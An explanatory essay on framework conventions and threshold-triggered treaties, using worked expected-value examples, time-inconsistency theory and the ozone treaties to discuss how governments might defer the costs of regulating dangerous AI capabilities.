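# Framework conventions and threshold-triggered treaties: agreeing early and deferring the costs

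## How a treaty can be agreed now and paid for later

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements. A threshold-triggered treaty is in force from the start, but its costly duties begin only once events cross a threshold defined in the text. Both let governments commit to addressing a danger before they are ready to pay for protection against it. Environmental law has relied on framework conventions since the 1970s. Threshold-triggered treaties are less familiar, though several draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) take that form.

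The dangers these treaties address have low salience, meaning that few voters or leaders rank them as urgent, so no government will spend much to reduce them now, even if they are large. A firm that must give up a product knows how much it will lose and will tell its government. The people who gain may live decades later or in another country, and if the protection works they may never learn that they needed it. Experts also disagree about the size of the danger, and as long as they do, governments have a reason to wait.

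Thomas Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, observes that decision-makers generally refuse costly environmental duties until they have reliable information about how serious the problem is. Waiting does harm mainly because states are slow to make treaties. The Nordic countries spent about a decade raising the problem of cross-border air pollution in one international body after another before they got a convention in 1979, and it set no firm limits on the main pollutants. Governments that wait for certainty before they negotiate add those years to the delay.

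### From signature to binding duty

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, and consenting to a treaty among many states usually takes two acts. First, a minister or head of government signs the text. Under most such treaties, signing announces an intention to join but creates no duty to carry out the terms. But Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make and leave treaties, obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

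After signing a treaty, a state ratifies it by depositing a formal document with the treaty's keeper, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations. By doing so, the state consents to all of the treaty's duties. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. This period can last indefinitely, because there is generally no deadline for ratifying a treaty that a state has signed, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

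Treaties set a condition for entry into force, the moment at which their duties become law for the states that have ratified. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications. The 1996 treaty that bans nuclear tests needs ratification by every state on a list, so any one of them can hold it up for all. A high threshold protects early joiners from bearing the burden alone, but it also lets states that have not ratified delay the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

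Treaties are hard to amend because, unless the text provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so governments must return to their parliaments each time the rules are tightened. In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, voted to ban exports of the waste from rich countries to poorer ones, but Gehring reports that the ban had still not entered into force in August 2006. Some treaties speed up changes to their technical annexes by having them take effect after a set period, often 90 days, for every member that does not object.

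An adjustment goes further, because it changes existing limits by a vote that binds all parties without new ratification. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied the procedure. He argued that states accepted it there because they already knew the chemicals well and expected to phase them out. If he is right, governments will let a vote determine their future costs when they can roughly foresee those costs, which they cannot do with a new and disputed danger.

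States can also leave a treaty. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, and the parties can release a state at any time if they all agree. Without such a clause, a state may withdraw on its own only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also argue that circumstances have changed, but article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes this very difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must have removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed their remaining duties. A state that signed a treaty naming a threshold will struggle to argue that it never foresaw the threshold, so a withdrawal clause is the easier way out.

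### Why a government will sign later what it refuses today

In an invented example, a safeguard costs 100 and prevents damage worth 400 if the danger is real. If the danger is not real, the money is wasted. One government puts the chance that the danger is real at 60 per cent, and another puts it at 5 per cent. The worried government would buy the safeguard today because it expects a gain of 140 (0.6 × 400 − 100). The sceptical government would not, because it expects a loss of 80 (0.05 × 400 − 100).

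When both governments promise to buy the safeguard only if the danger appears, the sceptic expects a gain of 0.05 × (400 − 100) = 15, because it sees a 95 per cent chance that it will pay nothing. The worried government also does better, with an expected gain of 0.6 × 300 = 180. Both can therefore sign the same treaty while still disagreeing about how likely the danger is.

This calculation holds only if a safeguard bought late works as well as one bought early. If waiting cuts the damage prevented from 400 to 250, the worried government's gain falls to 90, and it would rather have acted at once.

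The same logic underlies the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could guide a malicious actor through making a weapon of mass destruction. Developers would have to stop users from getting such advice from the model and stop terrorists from stealing it, and a developer that could do neither would have to hold off. People who think such a model is near expect the commitment to bring protection soon, while those who think it is remote or impossible expect it to require little of them beyond running tests. Companies have mostly made these promises voluntarily, but Karnofsky's argument applies equally to a regulator, and there is no obvious reason it should not apply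 to a treaty.

Deferral also gives governments time to gather the evidence they ask for before they accept anything expensive. A treaty can require this work from the first day through inexpensive standing duties, such as reporting, monitoring and joint research. Gehring thinks the effect is considerable, because a country finds it much harder to go on refusing once a jointly accepted assessment has shown that it exports pollution to its neighbours. He also notes that people who write general criteria before they know which cases will arise have less opportunity to favour themselves, and so tend to write fair ones. That should help a treaty whose costs are still hypothetical, but it helps less when everybody already knows which two or three states would reach the threshold first.

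Deferring the costs also makes a treaty easier to agree because the minister who signs can take credit for the promise and may be out of office when the duty falls due, leaving a successor to find the money.

### Two designs for the same danger

Suppose forty governments worry about AI models that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but cannot agree on how soon such models will exist.

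They might write a framework convention. It would state the aim of preventing such help and require each party to report on its most powerful models and cooperate in testing them, but it would put no limit on any model. It would also set up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where member states review the treaty and negotiate additions. Some years later, if enough governments had come to support limits, the conference would adopt a protocol, a separate treaty under the convention that sets specific limits and that each state must ratify for itself.

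Drafters might instead write a threshold-triggered treaty. The reporting and testing would be the same, but the text would already contain a limit barring parties from allowing the release of a model with the dangerous capability until safeguards of a stated strength are in place. The limit would take effect only when a threshold, meaning a stated measurement, event or finding, activated it. For AI, the threshold might be an amount of training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It might be a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Or it might be a result on a direct test of the dangerous capability.

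A threshold needs an activation rule, which determines who declares the threshold crossed and whether duties then start automatically, by vote, or unless a vote stops them. If duties need a vote to start, a reluctant group can block them by withholding its votes, whereas if they start by default, that group must assemble a majority to stop them. The *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 ozone treaty published on EUR-Lex, used the default approach, requiring a cut to half of 1986 levels unless the parties decided otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

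The dates below are invented, but they show where the cost falls.

| Moment | Framework convention with protocols | Threshold-triggered treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0, signature | Governments agree on aims, institutions and standing duties | Governments agree on all of these, and also on the limit, the threshold and the activation rule |
| Year 2, entry into force | Small costs: reports, monitoring, meetings | Small costs: reports, monitoring, meetings |
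| Years 3 to 7 | Parties argue over what a protocol should contain | Experts measure how near the threshold is |
| Year 8, the danger becomes plain | The conference adopts a protocol, and each state decides whether to ratify it | The activation rule applies |
| Large costs begin | Year 10 or later, for states that have ratified the protocol | Year 8 or soon after, for every party that has not withdrawn |

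A framework convention leaves the content of the duty to be decided later, while a threshold-triggered treaty fixes the content now and delays the duty's start. Negotiators of a framework convention can postpone the hard bargaining, which is why the 1992 climate convention could attract governments that had just refused to promise stable carbon dioxide emissions. Negotiators of a threshold-triggered treaty must do that bargaining at the beginning, with less evidence than they will have later, so their limit may fit the eventual danger badly. But they avoid having to seek governments' consent again when agreeing would bring immediate costs.

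Framework conventions have never avoided that second round. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, points out that they and their protocols remain subject to the ordinary law of treaties, and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. Their defenders rely on pressure from regular meetings, national reports and shared science, which in Gehring's account force reluctant governments to face the question repeatedly. Gehring also cites critics who doubt that treaties which begin without substance acquire it later, among them Lawrence Susskind, who called the approach "fundamentally flawed".

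Drafters can combine these designs. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution of the Mediterranean required each state to accept two substantive protocols when it ratified the convention, so no government could join without taking on substantive obligations. A framework convention could also include one protocol with a threshold.

### Why a good promise may not survive its due date

Suppose a teacher announces an exam for Friday to get students to study. If they study, the exam has served its purpose by Friday morning, and holding it would only give the class an unpleasant hour and the teacher a weekend of marking. The teacher's best decision is then to cancel it, so students who foresee this do not study.

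Economists call this time inconsistency, the problem that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the classic statement and uses houses on a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and people would stay away if it could convince them that it would never pay for dams and levees. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they are built, so they build there and the government pays for the dams and levees.

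Their proof needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ the choices that people make, and S the social good that the government wants to maximise. People look ahead, so their early choice x₁ depends on the policy that they expect later. A government that decides afresh in the second period picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

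where X₁ and X₂ are the rules that turn policies into people's choices. The best plan, chosen at the outset, has to satisfy a longer condition, with a further term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term measures the benefit that the later policy produces by changing earlier behaviour. By the second period, that behaviour can no longer change, so a government that considers only what it can still affect ignores the term and no longer has a reason to keep its promise.

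In a deferred treaty, π₂ is the decision to perform the duty when it falls due, and x₁ is what other states and companies do while they wait, meaning whether they build safeguards, share data or hold back their own projects because they expect everyone to comply. The benefits of those actions have already arrived by the time the duty falls due. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future correctly but breaks its plan anyway, because nothing makes later policymakers count how expectations of their choice affected people's earlier decisions. The scientific account accompanying the two economists' 2004 Nobel Prize in economics treats this as a fundamental problem in many policy decisions, including taxes and monetary policy.

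This problem has remedies. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most from letting anyone copy it, yet, as Kydland and Prescott note, few people would seriously propose to deny patents on that ground. Societies instead set a patent life as a general rule and judge the rule as a whole. But a patent office works inside one state, where courts can hold the government to its own law. A treaty has much weaker courts, if it has any, and involves several governments that will each want to know whether the others are paying. The government that has to pay may also be a different one from the government that signed, with different aims. The two-period model leaves this out by holding the social objective fixed.

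This weakness appears at different points in the two designs. Under a framework convention, a state that objects to the burden can decline to ratify the protocol without breaking any rule. Under a threshold-triggered treaty, it must dispute the measurement, use the activation rule to stall, withdraw, or openly breach the treaty, and other states can see and respond to any of these. Both designs depend on whether that visibility is enough to make a government keep a duty once the full burden applies, when it signed while the burden was small.

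## Deciding whether to defer the costs at all

A government that expects its partners to waver when a duty falls due may still do well to sign a deferred treaty, depending on what it could get instead. Sometimes it could get immediate protection, but more often, when the danger draws little attention, it could get no agreement at all.

### The signing calculation

In the safeguard example above, waiting cost nothing. In practice, the parties to a deferred treaty have costs from the first day, because they have to report, monitor and do research together. The illustrative figures below include these costs.

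Suppose a treaty would make its parties halt work on a technology once it crosses a stated threshold. One state puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. Halting would cost the state 100. If the technology crosses the threshold, a joint halt would spare the state harm worth 150. An immediate halt has an expected value of 0.1 × 150 − 100 = −85. A deferred halt, with standing duties that cost 2, has an expected value of 0.1 × (150 − 100) − 2 = +3. The state will refuse to halt now but will sign the deferred treaty.

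| Chance the state gives to the threshold | Value of halting now | Value of a deferred halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98.5 | −1.5 |
| 4% | −94 | 0 |
| 10% | −85 | +3 |
| 50% | −25 | +23 |
| 70% | +5 | +33 |

Let p be the chance that the threshold is reached, C the cost of halting, H the harm avoided and s the cost of the standing duties. An immediate halt is worthwhile only if p is greater than C/H, which is two-thirds here. The deferred treaty is worthwhile if p is greater than s/(H − C), which is 4 per cent. A state whose estimate of p is between these figures will sign the deferred treaty and refuse the immediate one. Even a state that puts p at 90 per cent prefers to defer, because it saves 100 if the threshold is never reached, but this assumes that a late halt works as well as an early one.

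That assumption matters a lot at low odds. At 10 per cent, the deferred treaty is worth 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0 to the state if the technology has spread so far by the time the halt begins that halting avoids only 120 of harm. The treaty is also worth nothing if a late halt works perfectly but the state is only 80 per cent sure that the others will join, since it then expects to avoid 0.8 × 150 = 120. A state therefore has to judge, when it signs, how far the others will comply years later.

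A state that puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to lose 1.5, so deferral alone cannot persuade it to join. Drafters could trim the standing duties until they cost that state less than 0.5, or offer it something it wants, such as access to shared research. States that think the threat is more likely could also pay it to join. A state that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects to gain 3, which more than covers the first state's loss of 1.5. But drafters can trim the duties only so far, because duties that cost almost nothing will probably produce little evidence of how near the threshold is.

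As in the safeguard example, states that disagree about the odds can sign the same text. They still have to agree on what would count as crossing the threshold and what the parties would then do, and some of their disagreement about the odds may shift to those questions. Once they have agreed, people can plan for the threshold. In an example from Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a company that expects its models to gain a dangerous capability in a certain number of years knows which protections it must have by then and can hire people to build them. A government could draw up the same kind of timetable for its laws and inspectors.

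The arithmetic leaves out the political benefits of signing. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester point out in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006) that a framework convention lets governments recognise that a problem may exist, draw experts to it and show campaigners that they take it seriously. A government gets these benefits at once, even if it thinks the danger is unlikely.

### Not yet knowing who will lose

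States may also be unsure which of them a rule would hurt. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who wrote about how people choose constitutions, called this the veil of uncertainty. The political scientist Oran Young applied their idea to bargaining between states in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but cannot predict how a rule will affect them over the years.

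Brennan and Buchanan argued that people agree more easily on rules than on particular decisions, because a rule covers many cases and lasts a long time. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because it plainly makes him poorer. But he might back a general rule ending political interference in all prices, because he cannot easily work out whether he would end up ahead. A long enough delay has a similar effect, according to the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001). Someone deciding a matter that will mainly affect distant descendants may know too little about them to favour their interests.

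Suppose ten similar states consider a rule that will one day cost one of them 100 and benefit each of them by 20. While nobody can tell which state will pay, each expects a cost of 10 and a net gain of 10, so all ten sign. Once everyone can see which state will pay, nine expect to gain 20 and the tenth expects to lose 80, so the tenth refuses.

States have a reason to settle terms early, while they don't know which of them will bear the costs. This is in tension with the usual reason for waiting, because the joint monitoring that resolves doubt about the danger can also show each state whether it will bear the costs. A framework convention that leaves the limits open until the science is firm may therefore start the hard bargaining just as states discover their interests. A threshold-triggered treaty fixes the limits while states are still unsure. This advantage is smaller where the likely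 losers are already clear, as they may be in advanced AI.

Uncertainty can also weaken commitments. *Sugaring off* (Young 2012), a summary of Young's life's research on environmental governance, argues that the less states know about how an agreement will affect them, the more likely they are to attach conditions to their commitments, choose agreements they can easily leave, or add sunset clauses, which end a commitment after a set time. A threshold is one such condition. Young adds that uncertain states may be more open to arguments about fairness, because each wants terms it could live with wherever it ends up. Drafters can thus expect states to be willing to sign but to ask for easy exits, and a treaty that grants them all may not bind anyone when the danger comes.

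### How waiting changes the bargaining

Scholars of international cooperation long held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years. A state might not shoot down a rival's spy satellite, for example, because it expects to lose its own in return. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but argued that it can make the agreement harder to reach. States must first choose among many possible deals, which they rank differently. The longer the deal will last, the more a favourable clause is worth, and the longer a state will hold out for it.

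In a hypothetical case, a treaty on offer is worth 4 a year to a state, and better terms would be worth 5. By holding out for a year, the state loses 4 now and gains 1 in every later year. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, accepting now is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, while holding out successfully is worth 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. If it values each year at half the year before, accepting is worth 8 and holding out only 5. So the patient state delays, even though it would be the more reliable partner once it had signed.

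The low odds that a deferred duty will ever apply do not make states less inclined to hold out for better terms, because those odds reduce what a state could gain by holding out and what it could lose by the same proportion. A veil of uncertainty helps more, since a state that cannot tell which clause will favour it has no particular clause to hold out for. A fixed date for signature can also help if missing it would be embarrassing. Drafters could lower the stakes by giving the terms a short life, but this would weaken the prospect of future dealings that makes states comply.

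Deferral also gives states time to improve their position before binding talks. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) analyses climate accords that leave binding commitments to a future negotiation. Countries can be expected to pollute too much in the meantime, because each bears only part of the damage. Beccherle and Tirole found that countries also use the interval to strengthen their bargaining position, through what the paper calls brinkmanship, effort substitution and raising a rival's cost. Emissions then stay high even after an agreement. This result is theoretical and shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

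Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by settling more of the terms at the start. Suppose governments expect a later protocol to halve emissions from whatever level each country has reached by then. A country that lets its emissions grow from 100 to 200 would get an allowance of 100 instead of 50. If the first treaty names a past year as the baseline, that growth doesn't raise the allowance. The ozone negotiators used a past year, 1986. A threshold-triggered treaty can settle every term in its text in advance, but a state may still manoeuvre over anything left open, such as a vote on whether the threshold has been crossed.

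Tingley describes a related bargaining problem. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, and the more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful course, even war. Under a framework convention, a state that is falling behind can expect a worse protocol with each year of waiting, so it should prefer to fix the terms now. The state that is pulling ahead has good reason to resist this.

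### Cheap promises and empty institutions

Some states may promise more under a threshold-triggered treaty because they think the threshold will never be reached. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on a proposal by Forethought, a research organisation, for a future convention on AI. Such promises help a negotiator who wants signatures, but they are a problem for parties that trust them, because a government that never expected to carry out its promises will have made no preparations.

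Framework conventions deliberately admit weakly committed states. Abbott and colleagues accept that some will even join insincerely, and hope that shared research and regular discussion will bring them round. They note that states that still doubted the need for action accepted the European air pollution convention and the ozone convention because neither required anything specific of them. Their early membership is useful if they do learn.

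The cost of the standing duties can also indicate whether a state takes the threshold seriously. In the signing calculation, if a state acts on the odds alone and pays 2 for standing duties, it must believe that the threshold has at least a 4 per cent chance of being reached. If membership is free, a signature reveals nothing about belief. Drafters who want to know which members are serious should therefore ask for something that costs a little, such as inspections or a contribution to a shared laboratory, and accept that some states will stay away. The test is rough, because a state may also join for prestige or for access to the research.

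A treaty may even leave the world less safe if governments can point to its meetings whenever somebody asks them to act. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls such bodies "empty institutions". *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, in which Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention for AI, takes up his phrase and warns that governments may treat vague duties as the most they have to do and put off urgent measures. It also repeats Matz-Lück's point that states which settle for a framework convention have usually reached a stalemate already, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

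They reply that almost any agreement may be better than leaving the field unregulated, because regular meetings can fill gaps later and ambitious governments remain free to go further at home. This argument works only if the alternative was no agreement at all. If enough states would have signed a specific limit, a framework convention wastes that opportunity, which may last only a few years. Villalobos and Maas would reduce the risk by writing a list of required protocols into the convention, perhaps with deadlines.

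### The nanotechnology convention

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, shows what deferring costs can and cannot do about a danger that gets little attention. Abbott and colleagues, three law professors at Arizona State University, proposed their framework convention in the *Environmental Law Reporter* in December 2006. Governments and companies were investing heavily in the technology, but regulators had too little data to set exposure limits or restrict particular products. The professors feared that strict rules would stifle useful products and that having no rules would make the public distrust the technology.

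Their convention would have imposed few duties beyond procedural ones. Countries would have published data on their own measures. A scientific committee, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would have reported on what was known about the risks, and working groups would have covered areas such as workplaces, food and medicine. Companies would have managed their products under voluntary safety programmes, with governments negotiating the minimum requirements and overseeing the results. The professors wanted governments in charge because of the record of ICANN, the private body that manages the internet's domain names. Its critics, and eventually its own president, argued that it lacked the standing to make policy without government backing.

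They expected nanotechnology to be easier to regulate than the climate. Climate rules impose large costs on established industries, raise the question of who should pay for past emissions, and divide oil producers from low-lying islands. Nanotechnology was so new that rules would apply mostly to future products, and nearly every country wanted it to develop safely.

Governments have not adopted such a convention. One failure cannot prove why, but the contrast with climate is suggestive. The climate convention faced much fiercer opposition, yet negotiators finished it in about 18 months, and 154 countries signed it in 1992. The negotiators had a mandate from the United Nations General Assembly and a deadline, the summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. Nanotechnology had no obvious victims, which Abbott and colleagues cite as an advantage, but this probably also meant that no minister had to justify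 doing nothing. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had each concluded that voluntary industry programmes suited the early stage of the technology, which gave them an easier alternative to a treaty. Deferring the costs removes one reason to refuse a treaty, but someone still has to want it enough to start negotiations.

### Choosing among five forms

The choice of form depends mostly on whether late protection will still work and whether negotiators can already describe the protection they want. If late protection will fail, states that believe in the danger should seek a specific treaty now, even with few members. But Villalobos and Maas warn that a treaty written in haste could fix the rules on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

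They favour a hybrid for AI, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules on shipping the waste and left liability for damage to a protocol. A hybrid suits a subject with several dangers, some better understood than others, because negotiators can deal with the urgent one in the main text and let the others wait.

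If protection can wait and negotiators can already describe it, they can write it into a threshold-triggered treaty. If they cannot describe it yet, a framework convention can commit governments to study the problem and meet. Governments that will not accept even that may still promise to convene talks at a stated moment. Forethought proposes a promise of this kind in a work-in-progress note. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel judged that an "intelligence explosion" was starting, meaning that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on matters such as new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, although the United States would probably have the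 last word.

The note's author treats immediate regulation as the most compelling alternative. The case for waiting is that leaders would know more by then, would take the danger more seriously and could use better AI to help them deliberate. A planned convention would also give researchers a reason to draft proposals in advance. One objection in the note, which applies to every deferred treaty, is that leaders who see the danger coming will hold talks anyway, while leaders who don't will refuse to pause when the threshold is reached. The author answers that people can significantly raise the chance that leaders will see the danger coming and respond well, but offers no evidence for this. A month may also be too short, and if progress is very fast, the danger could arrive before the delegates have gathered.

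| Form | What states settle at signature | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific treaty now | Detailed duties that apply at once | Late protection would fail, and enough states believe in the danger to pay today | Few members, and rules that are hard to change if they prove wrong |
| Framework convention | Aims, institutions and standing duties | States accept that there may be a problem but cannot yet describe the remedy | The protocols may come late or never, while states manoeuvre for better terms |
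| Hybrid | Detailed duties on agreed points, general duties on the rest | One part of the problem is urgent or settled and the others are not | The disputed parts can hold up the agreed ones during negotiation |
| Threshold-triggered treaty | The full duty, the threshold and the activation rule | States can describe the remedy and the warning sign but disagree about the odds | The duty may fit the eventual danger badly, or start too late |
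| Promise to convene talks | A moment for negotiation and perhaps a short pause | Governments will accept no duties yet, and events will leave time to negotiate | All the hard bargaining remains, under pressure of time |

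## Writing a framework and reaching a first protocol: the ozone treaties

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. At the time, nobody had observed any loss of ozone. World production of CFCs had grown from 150,000 tonnes in 1960 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on the work of the American negotiator Richard Benedick. Benedick recalled in 2001 that the theory met derision and fierce debate before scientists proved it.

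Governments responded with a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol in 1987, and richer countries had to stop consuming the main CFCs by 1996. This is the best-known success of the two-step method, and a drafter who wants to copy it needs to know how much of the result was due to the method.

### A convention without limits

In 1980 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) recommended that governments cut their use of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and allow no new production capacity (UNEP 1985). In May 1981 the council set up an ozone working group to draft a global framework convention. The drafting took almost four years, and 36 states met in Vienna in March 1985 to finish it.

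The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment, within their means and capabilities. They must also cooperate in research and observation, and exchange information, including commercial data on production, use and trade. An annex lists, in no order of priority, the chemicals that scientists suspected of affecting ozone, including CFCs but also carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour.

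One duty looks like an if-then commitment. Each party must adopt policies to limit or reduce activities under its control "should it be found" that they have, or are likely to have, adverse effects by altering the ozone layer. But the text does not specify who makes the finding, what evidence is enough or how large the reduction must be, so a government that did not want to act could conclude that no such finding had been made.

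The Convention was more exact about procedure. The conference of the parties could adopt protocols if the secretariat circulated the text six months ahead, and only parties to the Convention could join them. States could not use reservations to exempt themselves from particular clauses, and they could leave only after four years and with a year's notice. Enforcement was weak. Sixteen delegations, among them Britain, France and West Germany, recorded their regret that one party could not force another to have a dispute settled by an outside body.

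The Vienna conference also considered a draft protocol on CFCs but did not agree on one. According to Central College's account, the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland wanted to ban non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, and the Community had adopted a capacity cap that left its producers room to increase production.

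Neither proposal would have dealt with the problem for long. In *Facing a Distant Threat*, his speech to the conference, UNEP's director Mostafa Tolba noted that production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1983 was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak. Since 1976, however, use in spray cans had fallen by 51 per cent while other uses had risen by 36 per cent. A ban on spray cans would not have limited the growing uses, and a capacity cap would have limited them only once factories were full.

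The negotiators then adopted a resolution, in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), asking Tolba to convene a new working group without waiting for the Convention to enter into force. They also asked governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, authorised a diplomatic conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987", and called on states to control their emissions as far as practicable in the meantime. Japan objected that the decision whether to continue should await the findings of a scientific committee. The resolution was not binding, but it was more useful than leaving a protocol to the conference of the parties because it set a convenor, a programme of work and a target year.

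### The Montreal clauses

Governments held the second part of their workshop at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, and the working group received UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) as background for its talks. By July 1987 the group had a draft with many terms still open. Tolba had inserted the figures himself after informal consultations. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) shows the undecided terms in brackets, so comparing it with the treaty governments adopted in Montreal on 16 September shows what they settled at the end.

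The final text, which Britain printed as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limits five CFCs as a group. Each gas has a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential, that expresses its harm relative to CFC-11. A country's consumption is

C = Σ wᵢ × (productionᵢ + importsᵢ − exportsᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of gas i. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 100 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8. Its level is 180, and halving it means reaching 90. The country could halve both gases. It could also give up CFC-11 entirely and keep all its CFC-113, which would bring it to 80. Governments could therefore spare whichever uses were hardest to replace, and negotiators did not have to bargain over each gas.

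From July 1989, consumption could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit was to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Production had similar limits but could exceed them by 10 to 15 per cent of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. The parties also agreed to freeze consumption of three halons, gases used mainly to fight fires, from 1992.

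#### The halving clause

The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. Companies had to plan for the cut, but a sceptical government could accept it because the protocol required an expert review in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and the parties had to take those reviews into account in any decision to cancel.

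The July draft would have let countries with half of global consumption cancel the cut. The final version raised the share to two-thirds, so countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could keep the cut even if all the others wanted to drop it. The legal experts who prepared the draft had also noticed that states outside the treaty might not report their consumption, which would make shares of the global total impossible to calculate. The final text counts only the parties' consumption.

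Tightening the cuts needed less support than cancelling them. Under the adjustment clause, two-thirds of the parties voting could deepen the cuts if they represented half of the parties' consumption, and the decision bound everyone six months after notice went out. In July the legal experts had been unsure whether changes adopted by majority would bind states that voted against them. In Montreal, governments resolved this by making adjustments "binding on all Parties". Adding a new chemical was harder because it required an amendment, which had to be ratified.

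#### Starting date and membership

The Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement protected early joiners, because eleven small countries could have met the ratification requirement on their own. The Convention also had to be in force first, and it still lacked the necessary ratifications when governments met in Montreal.

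The start date itself influenced when governments ratified. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Community, promised that its members would ratify the Convention soon enough for the Protocol to start on time, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). Seven member states and the Community deposited their ratifications of the Protocol together on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the deadline.

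The protocol also let a country with a CFC plant already under construction and written into its national legislation add the plant's output to its 1986 level, subject to a per-person limit. This suited the Soviet Union, which had plants in its five-year plan. The Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if all of them joined the protocol. A state that joined late immediately had to take on every duty then binding the original members, so it could not gain time by waiting.

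#### The grace period

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each limit by ten years. The July draft had offered a lower ceiling, of 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms, and a delay of five or ten years. These countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted refrigerators as cheap as those the rich countries already had. Their baseline would be their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

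A future baseline rewards a country for consuming more before the baseline date, and Beccherle and Tirole predict that countries will do so. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person limited the reward but still left a lot of room for growth. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in the late 1980s, so they could have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year without breaking any rule, more than two-thirds of world production in 1974. Neither had signed the Protocol when it took effect.

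#### The trade ban

Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside it. They would then list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and each party that did not object to the list would ban those imports too. Within five years they would consider whether to restrict imports of products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFC-113. From 1993, a party that exported CFCs to a state outside the Protocol could no longer subtract the shipment from its own consumption, so the export counted against its allowance.

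These rules kept producers from moving to countries without limits and selling back into countries that had them. They also made staying out of the protocol expensive, but a state that stayed out was exempt if it could show that it met the limits. The July draft had capped this exemption at two or three years, with a possible extension, and the final text removed the cap.

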